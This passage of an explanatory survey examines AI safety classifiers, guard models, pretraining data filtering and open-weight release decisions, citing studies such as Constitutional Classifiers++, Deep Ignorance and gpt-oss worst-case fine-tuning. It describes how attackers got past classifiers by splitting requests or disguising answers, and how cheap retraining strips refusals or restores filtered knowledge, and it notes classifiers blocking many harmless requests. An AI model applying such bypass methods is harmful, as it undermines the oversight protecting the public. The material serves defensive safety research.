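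One explanation is that Qwen3Guard had trained on the published prompts, or very similar ones, and learned to recognise their style. The new prompts were also harder. No guard scored above 51% on them, and some of the prompts were ambiguous. In one, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's supplier database, and a guard that allows this request is not obviously wrong. Young acknowledges that the results cannot prove contamination. A fairer check would use new prompts written as bluntly as the old ones. Either way, a high score on public prompts is weak evidence of how a guard will handle an attacker who writes something new.

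Young suggests that small guards may do better because they memorise less of their training data. The ShieldGemma results suggest the opposite, because the smaller model's advantage came from the published prompts. On the new prompts, it got 40 right and the larger model got 43.

### Smaller guards are easier to fool

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that a superficial cue in a harmful answer could make a guard label the answer harmless. They measured the share of harmful answers that a guard first judged correctly and then incorrectly. Averaged over six test settings, this share was higher for the smaller version in all three families with two sizes.

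| Family | Sizes compared | How much more often the smaller guard was fooled |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 1 billion and 8 billion | 6.3 points |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion and 8 billion | 7.5 points |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion and 8 billion | 7.0 points |

The GuardReasoner result is the strongest evidence because both model sizes were trained on the same known dataset, which makes it close to a matched comparison. Meta and Alibaba have not disclosed the training data for the other two families. The pattern is strong but not universal, since the larger model did slightly worse in two of the 18 individual comparisons. This pattern also fits the FAR.AI team's finding that smaller classifiers lost more of their protection when an attack changed slightly.

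Both studies tested the same two Llama Guard models, and the smaller one did better in one study and worse in the other. The results are compatible because one study measured how much harmful text the guards caught and the other measured how easily a cue misled them. Suppose a small guard catches 58 of 100 harmful answers and the cue fools it on 12 of those, while a large guard catches 22 and the cue fools it on five. The small guard still catches 46 answers to the large one's 17, even though the cue fooled it on more answers. A guard that flags a lot of text can therefore score well on a test made up mostly of harmful text and still be easy to mislead.

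Training data mattered more than size here too. In one setting, the cue fooled a 4-billion-parameter guard on 5% of harmful answers and a 7-billion-parameter guard on 38%. The smaller guard had trained on a dataset with a wider variety of safe answers. Feng and colleagues also cut the average failure rate across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining, by suppressing a few internal components linked to the mistake.

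### The same training at several sizes

Other 2026 results suggest that size adds little once a guard has good training. *UniGuard* (2026) applied one training method to existing guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, then tested them on kinds of input they had not trained on. The 4-billion-parameter guard did slightly better than the smallest in two tests and matched it in a third. The 8-billion-parameter guard did not consistently beat the 4-billion one. All three received the same added training, so this is good evidence that the method helps small guards about as much as large ones.

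Guards can also be very small and still do well on public tests. These tests usually report an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Here P is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and R is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports tests in which its 8-billion-parameter guard had the highest average F1 on prompts and its 0.6-billion-parameter guard came second, ahead of several larger rivals. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a 0.3-billion-parameter guard that came within 1.7 points of the best average on prompts and responded up to 16.6 times faster than larger guards. The largest model in that comparison, the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma, did much worse than several smaller ones. Qwen3Guard's fall is a reason to expect all of these guards to score lower on unfamiliar attacks.

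Small guards do well partly because they only have to give a short verdict. *EMBGuard* (2026) covers guards that check a robot's plans for physical danger. A specialised model with 4 billion parameters spotted risks as well as or better than several larger general-purpose models, but larger models were better at describing the hazard in words.

### Small classifiers around frontier models

AI companies now use small guard models to protect their largest models. Anthropic's first published system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model and raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper replacement.

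The old system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a request across harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The new classifiers therefore read the prompt and the answer together. To save money, a simple detector called a linear probe first screens all traffic by calculating a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations as the model writes each token. The probe passes the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

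The table compares the new system with three earlier designs. A serious break is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
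| One classifier reading both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a Haiku 4.5 classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused one request in 2,000 and used about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier. Cunningham and colleagues also call it the most robust of the four, but the evidence for that is weak. Testers found one serious break in 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have expected about four, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

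Size still made some difference. The Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more of about 7,000 recorded attacks than a classifier about a third of its size from the same training pipeline. The probe did nearly as well as the Haiku classifier with almost no extra computation. For a main model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard. But a probe relies on the large model's processing of the text, so it is hardly a small model in its own right. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked best, since the two tended to make different mistakes.

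*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar division of labour among open-weight guards. A model with 0.8 billion parameters checks every request, and a larger one handles the difficult cases.

### One model, two products

In June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, with classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the safeguards are still the only difference between the two.

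Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a founder whose company routes customers' requests to different models told Axios that the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

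False alarms can also make the main model look less capable. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the weaker fallback model. A company that tested only the guarded model would have missed those attacks.

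On June 12, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models because it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's classifiers. The bypass led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

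Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameter count and were trained with the same amount of compute, so they fall on the same side of any compute threshold, although one will help a user with a cyberattack far more readily than the other. To find out how safe a product is, a regulator has to test the main model, its guards and any fallback model together. A threshold could still help identify models powerful enough to need guards. It may be even more useful for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run it without the guards.

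## Deep Ignorance and Evo 2: leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Without external guards, any lasting protection in an open-weight model has to be in its parameters. Refusal training provides little protection of this kind, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals and leave the knowledge in place. In data filtering, the developer removes text about the dangerous subject before pretraining, so that the model never learns the subject and an attacker has to teach it to the model.

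Developers use refusal training to improve a model's default behaviour and attack resistance, and data filtering to lower its worst-case capability. Filtering makes a model safe by deliberately leaving it incapable in only one subject. Unlike CroissantLLM, which was weak at almost everything, a filtered model can stay good at other subjects.

Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning, but so far the effects have not lasted. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can undo existing methods within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each a single update to the model's parameters.

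### A filter with two stages

O'Brien's team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. To avoid working with dangerous material, they used proxy knowledge, which is biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A public set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP-Bio tests for this knowledge.

In the first stage of the filter, a simple program searched every document for technical terms that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had extracted from research papers on the proxy subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the training data. The rest went to the second stage, where a classifier with about 400 million parameters separated documents about the subject from those that only shared some of its vocabulary. Building and running both stages added 0.83%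 to the compute needed to train a model.

The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. It discarded 8.4% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model and text filtered in different ways for the others, repeating a little of the filtered text to reach the same total. Each run used about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a three-hundredth of the EU's threshold. Because only the data differed, the experiment isolates the effect of filtering better than any comparison of released models could, but it can't show how size matters.

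### What the filtered models knew

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four options should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that never showed the model the options together, and instead measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately. The table gives the results, with the average of four general tests in the last column.

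| Filter | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then two-stage for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. They stayed above chance when they could see the options, perhaps because some questions still contained clues that helped them guess. Filtering did little or no damage to general ability. The apparent gain of 1.8 points in the third row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is probably not a benefit of filtering.

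The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, and they acknowledge that their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. The filter therefore had only a modest amount of knowledge to keep out, and none of the models was close to being able to help with a real weapon.

### How much retraining they withstood

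The researchers imitated an attacker by retraining the models on text about the proxy subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models protected only after pretraining.

Ordinary retraining can also weaken some safeguards. Circuit breaking, one of the alternatives to filtering, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text. This protection quickly wore off when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but not the effects of filtering.

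A safeguard ten times stronger than a very weak one may still be weak. The 305 million tokens are less than 0.06% of the text used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much, since someone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard costs less than $100 in computing.

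That price assumes the attacker already has suitable text, and getting it may be the larger obstacle. The WMDP tests and datasets, which cover several subjects, cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. But nobody has measured how much of that material an attacker would need.

### Supplied information and bad behaviour

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such text itself. The researchers point out that a person could use the same search engine, so the model may add little. It could add more if the person can find the papers but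 can't understand them.

Circuit breaking helped here by stopping models from using the supplied text. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection across the attacks tested. No combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for general bad behaviour. In two earlier studies, researchers removed toxic or other harmful text from pretraining, and the models were sometimes easier to attack, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help criminals from almost any text. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Developers would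 probably need other methods to reduce sycophancy or deception.

The team also tried teaching models false biology. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the proxy questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Whether filtering works better in larger models

*Deep Ignorance* tested only one model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. The second method discards less of the useful text. It replaces each medical token with a placeholder and skips it when updating the parameters.

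They measured the effect by estimating how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 7,000 times less than the compute actually used. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. Both factors grew with model size.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, on subjects including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. They suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text. A larger model has room for specialist knowledge, so it loses more when the specialist text is missing.

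Although the gap grows with size, a larger filtered model can still outperform a smaller unfiltered one. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of protein sequences with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. On one test involving viral proteins, the score rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, and by 0.071 from the smallest to the largest filtered model. The largest filtered model still scored higher than the smallest unfiltered one, so here a large difference in size outweighed the targeted training.

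Attackers also care how quickly they can restore the missing knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) retrained models of four sizes on medical papers until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took.

| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
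|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With document filtering alone, the attacker needed about 0.1 million tokens at every model size. Because larger models use more compute per token, the attacker's compute rose about sevenfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the developer's pretraining compute rose about 83-fold. By this measure, filtering did not become much harder to undo as models grew, even though its initial effect increased.

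These token counts are far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text. Those predictions can improve long before the model answers difficult questions correctly.

The last column of the table shows the researchers' own method, which adds active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, to make it worse at predicting them. At 1 billion parameters, retraining took 20 times as long as with filtering alone, but the model did slightly worse on general and biology questions. The researchers used weaker suppression at the largest size to protect general ability, so the last row is not strictly comparable with the others. However, the weaker suppression is unlikely to have caused the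 increase.

Even then, the attacker needed only about 0.01% as many tokens as the developer used in pretraining. The advantage over filtering individual tokens also didn't last through a longer attack, after which the two kinds of model did about equally well on medical questions.

The evidence from the protein models is similarly mixed. Restoring the lost ability took more compute as models grew, from at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 650 million parameters to between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 3 billion. But even the most expensive case cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues did each training run only once and tested one kind of model, so exactly how fast the compute rises with model size is uncertain.

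No published test settles what happens at the frontier. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a handful in the prompt. The reversals on the inverse scaling tasks are a reason to take this warning seriously. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether larger models need more extensive filtering as an open question.

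Filtering can be combined with refusal training. Some researchers had worried that a model must know about a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But the model trained with whole documents filtered out refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

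### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. It also depends on accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents only at a setting where most of what it flags is harmless.

Shilov and colleagues keep the unwanted text in the training data but confine what the model learns from it to a small part of the network reserved for that subject. When the model trains on text labelled as being on the subject, only the reserved parameters change. After training, the developer sets these parameters to zero, which removes the knowledge stored in them. Text on the subject that the labels missed also tends to change the reserved parameters most, because they already handle the subject, so labelling mistakes do less harm than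 in ordinary filtering.

The researchers tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. An attacker needed 92 million tokens to restore the lost knowledge, the same number as with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, and seven times as many as with unlearning. Training on other subjects became 6% less efficient. In separate tests, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as models grew, but those models had only 8 million to 64 million parameters.

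Roland and colleagues gave each sensitive subject its own removable module. A company could switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories, or delete it before publishing the parameters. This took one training run instead of the five needed for separate filtered models. With complete labels, the results were close to those of filtering at every model size tested. When half the training text had no labels, the modular model did much better than the filtered one. With its modules removed, it predicted text on the sensitive subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of the same training, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

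The larger modular models also seemed harder to retrain, but the test favoured them because the simulated attacker had about half a million tokens at every size, which is a smaller share of pretraining as models grow. A real attacker could use more. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and they do not know how later fine-tuning would affect the separation.

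Adding removable parts to a finished model is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move hazardous knowledge into new experts in an already pretrained mixture-of-experts model. With only the rule used by Shilov and colleagues, the model still scored 68.4% on questions about hazardous knowledge after the new experts were removed, because the original experts had already learned the answers. Adding two more mechanisms lowered the score further. This is another reason to deal with dangerous knowledge during pretraining, which only the original developer can do.

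### Evo 2

Evo 2, one of the models that raise concerns about biology, learns from DNA rather than ordinary text. The Arc Institute in California led its development. It predicts the next nucleotide, one of the four "letters" of the genetic code, much as a language model predicts the next word. Scientists can use it to estimate how a genetic change will affect an organism and to write new DNA sequences.

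*ViroBench* (2026) lists versions of Evo 2 with 1 billion, 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) reports that Evo 2 was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. If each nucleotide counts as a token, the formula for training compute gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the largest version. This is three times the compute used for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and less than a quarter of the EU's threshold.

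Evo 2's parameters are public, so the developers could not rely on monitoring or refusals. They left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that this made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses, as intended. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) later found that fine-tuning could in some cases quickly restore the missing knowledge, which suggests that the exclusion is not a durable safeguard by itself.

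Leaving dangerous data out of training may be a weaker safeguard for biological models than for chatbots. Text that explains how to do something dangerous is scarce and hard to assemble, but Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases. They suggest restricting access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. Their results give some support to restricting data, because models trained without data on a family of viruses learned little about it from other proteins.

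### A lower threshold for biology

The United States once had a separate compute threshold for models like Evo 2. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's developers first described it publicly.

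A general-purpose model spreads its training compute over law, fiction, computer code and other subjects, so only a small part goes into biology. A model trained on DNA uses all its compute on biology, so it can become powerful in that field with far less, and it may be dangerous there even if it cannot write a sentence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns in its explainer *Breaking down the Biden AI EO screening DNA synthesis and biorisk* that people could misuse such specialised tools to design harmful molecules or evade safety screening.

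By the estimate above, the largest Evo 2 used about 22 times as much compute as the biological threshold but only about 2% of the general one. Kimi K2 used slightly more compute than Evo 2 but would have been exempt, because the order's threshold depended on training data and Kimi K2 is a general-purpose language model.

The order also took account of the weakness of refusal training by including models with safeguards against misuse in its definition of a potentially dangerous model. In an annotated copy of the order from the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre explained that users could easily train such safeguards away, and that modifying a model might cost only a few hundred dollars.

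Some capable biological models would have fallen below even the lower threshold. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest protein model with roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a seventeenth of the threshold. Retraining it to restore its knowledge of viral proteins took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of the threshold.

A regulator also can't tell from training compute whether a developer filtered the data, since Evo 2 would have needed about as much compute with the viral genomes as without them. A regulator that wanted to credit developers for filtering would have to ask what they left out, then test how quickly someone could teach it to the model.

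## gpt-oss and the decision to release weights

Anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose parameters (weights) are public, so the decision to release weights depends on the model's worst-case capability. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested only the version they planned to publish, with its safeguards in place. Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make them.

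### Two sizes with the same safeguards

Both gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token, while gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. The larger model fits on a single data-centre GPU, and the smaller can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

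Training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. At the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, about 10¹⁵ operations per second, that comes to roughly 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Real training runs are slower, so the total is probably well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

OpenAI trained both models to refuse harmful requests and describes the same process for each, so comparing their default scores is close to a matched comparison. The table also includes o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of unpublished size. Higher scores are safer, and the first two rows are unweighted averages across the card's categories.

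| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers in difficult conversations | 88.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Safe answers to known jailbreaks | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| Keeping to the developer's rules when a user tries to override them | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

The larger model did slightly better on harmful requests and much better at following the developer's rules. It gave wrong answers to 78% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 91% for the smaller model. On the difficult conversations, the smaller model still beat o4-mini.

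### Testing the worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the larger gpt-oss model, but not the smaller one, as an attacker might. OpenAI assumed the attacker was a skilled group with at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. One retrained version almost never refused requests and kept its general ability. Others also received extra training in biology or hacking.

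OpenAI compared the results with the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 below High and had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. If the retrained gpt-oss did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss was below High too.

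The researchers used four main biology tests and compared the results with the scores of human experts.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Higher |
| Tacit Knowledge | Choose answers that people usually learn only by doing the work | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for a group's most common answers | In between |
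| ProtocolQA | Explain what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure | 42% for the median expert | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for procedures that are not online | 36.4% for a strong expert | Lower |

On the first test, the released model refused every question and so scored zero, while the retrained model scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released model would have learned almost nothing about this risk.

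The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests. On those, the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1, then a leading open model.

The extra training helped less with hacking. On professional-level exercises, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3, and its small improvement over the original could have been due to chance. No model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute these failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make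 that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining text and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut had little visible effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose data OpenAI had not cut. Halving the data is much weaker than the near-complete removal in *Deep Ignorance*.

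OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field.

### How much risk the release added

OpenAI also argued that people could already download models about as capable as gpt-oss. This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing technology allows. If an attacker can get the same help from another model, withholding gpt-oss deprives other users of it without protecting anyone.

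OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, but on most tests at least one other model scored close to it. The clearest exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss beat all three even before retraining. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

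OpenAI did not retrain the rival models or give them the same tools, so the comparison wasn't matched. This makes the conclusion more believable, because the same treatment would probably have raised the rivals' scores and reduced gpt-oss's advantage.

However, test scores don't measure how easy a model is to use. gpt-oss-120b has about a ninth as many parameters as Kimi K2 and uses less than a sixth as many per token. An attacker who can't afford the hardware for K2 might still be able to run gpt-oss-120b, so a release can add risk even when a larger model with the same score is already available. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they did not measure.

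Marginal risk also depends on when a company assesses it. SecureBio compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek-R1, the strongest open model available at the time, and found that gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI found both competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. If OpenAI had decided before those releases, the same model would have seemed to add more risk.

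This reasoning can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, even if the total increase in risk is large. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a biology test, each developer can call the difference negligible, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI addressed absolute risk by finding that gpt-oss was below High, so its assessment depends heavily on how it defines High.

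### What the outside reviewers criticised

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its methods: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out eight of them and partly addressed a ninth. The ninth asked OpenAI to state clearly what would lead it to rate a model High. OpenAI replied that it weighs test results, possible attacks and available safeguards together. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them.

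The missing thresholds matter because o3, the model OpenAI used for comparison, was already close to High. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. One recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model was High, because it imperfectly reflects real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept the test because no other gave the same information, and also added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 again fell short of the experts. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether passing one more test would have stopped the release.

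METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or what might happen if a better-funded group, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and published the result.

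The test may also have underestimated what a determined attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used limited training data and simple tools, so a larger effort might have produced a more dangerous model.

### Danger without safeguards grows with size

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, was glad that OpenAI had stopped at 120 billion parameters, because he thought a smaller open model carried less risk of misuse. OpenAI retrained only one size of model in its worst-case study, so the results can't show whether he was right.

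Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested it on two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They measured each model with its safeguards and again after removing them. No public test grades real instructions for making weapons, and publishing one would be dangerous, so the team at FAR.AI combined two safer measurements:

danger score = share of dangerous requests answered × share of knowledge questions correct

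The dangerous requests came from a new set of questions about weapons and cyberattacks. The knowledge questions came from WMDP, the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that answers 80% of the requests and gets 85% of the knowledge questions right scores 0.68 (0.80 × 0.85). The "safety gap" is a model's score without its safeguards minus its score with them.

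The table gives the biology results for one of the ways the researchers removed the safeguards. Because of rounding, some gaps differ by 0.01 from those calculated from the other columns.

| Model | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3B | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama 8B | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama 70B | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
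| Llama 405B | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow. The growth is uneven, and the gap can be a misleading measure of danger. The two smallest Qwen models had small or negative gaps because they answered about three quarters of the dangerous requests even with their safeguards, so there was little protection to remove. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a smaller gap than the 8-billion one for a similar reason. The score without safeguards, which is a better estimate of worst-case capability, doubled from the smallest Llama to the largest and more than tripled from the smallest Qwen to the 72-billion-parameter one.

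These scores probably understate the difference between small and large models. The smallest Llama answered 57% of the biology questions correctly and the largest 85%. But O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can score 46% on the same test by always choosing the longest answer, so the smallest Llama may have known very little. Removing the safeguards also damaged small models more. On harmless trivia, the smallest Llama's answer-quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while the largest model's fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Llama's danger score rose more steeply in the other two subjects, from 0.22 to 0.64 in chemistry and from 0.21 to 0.54 in cybersecurity.

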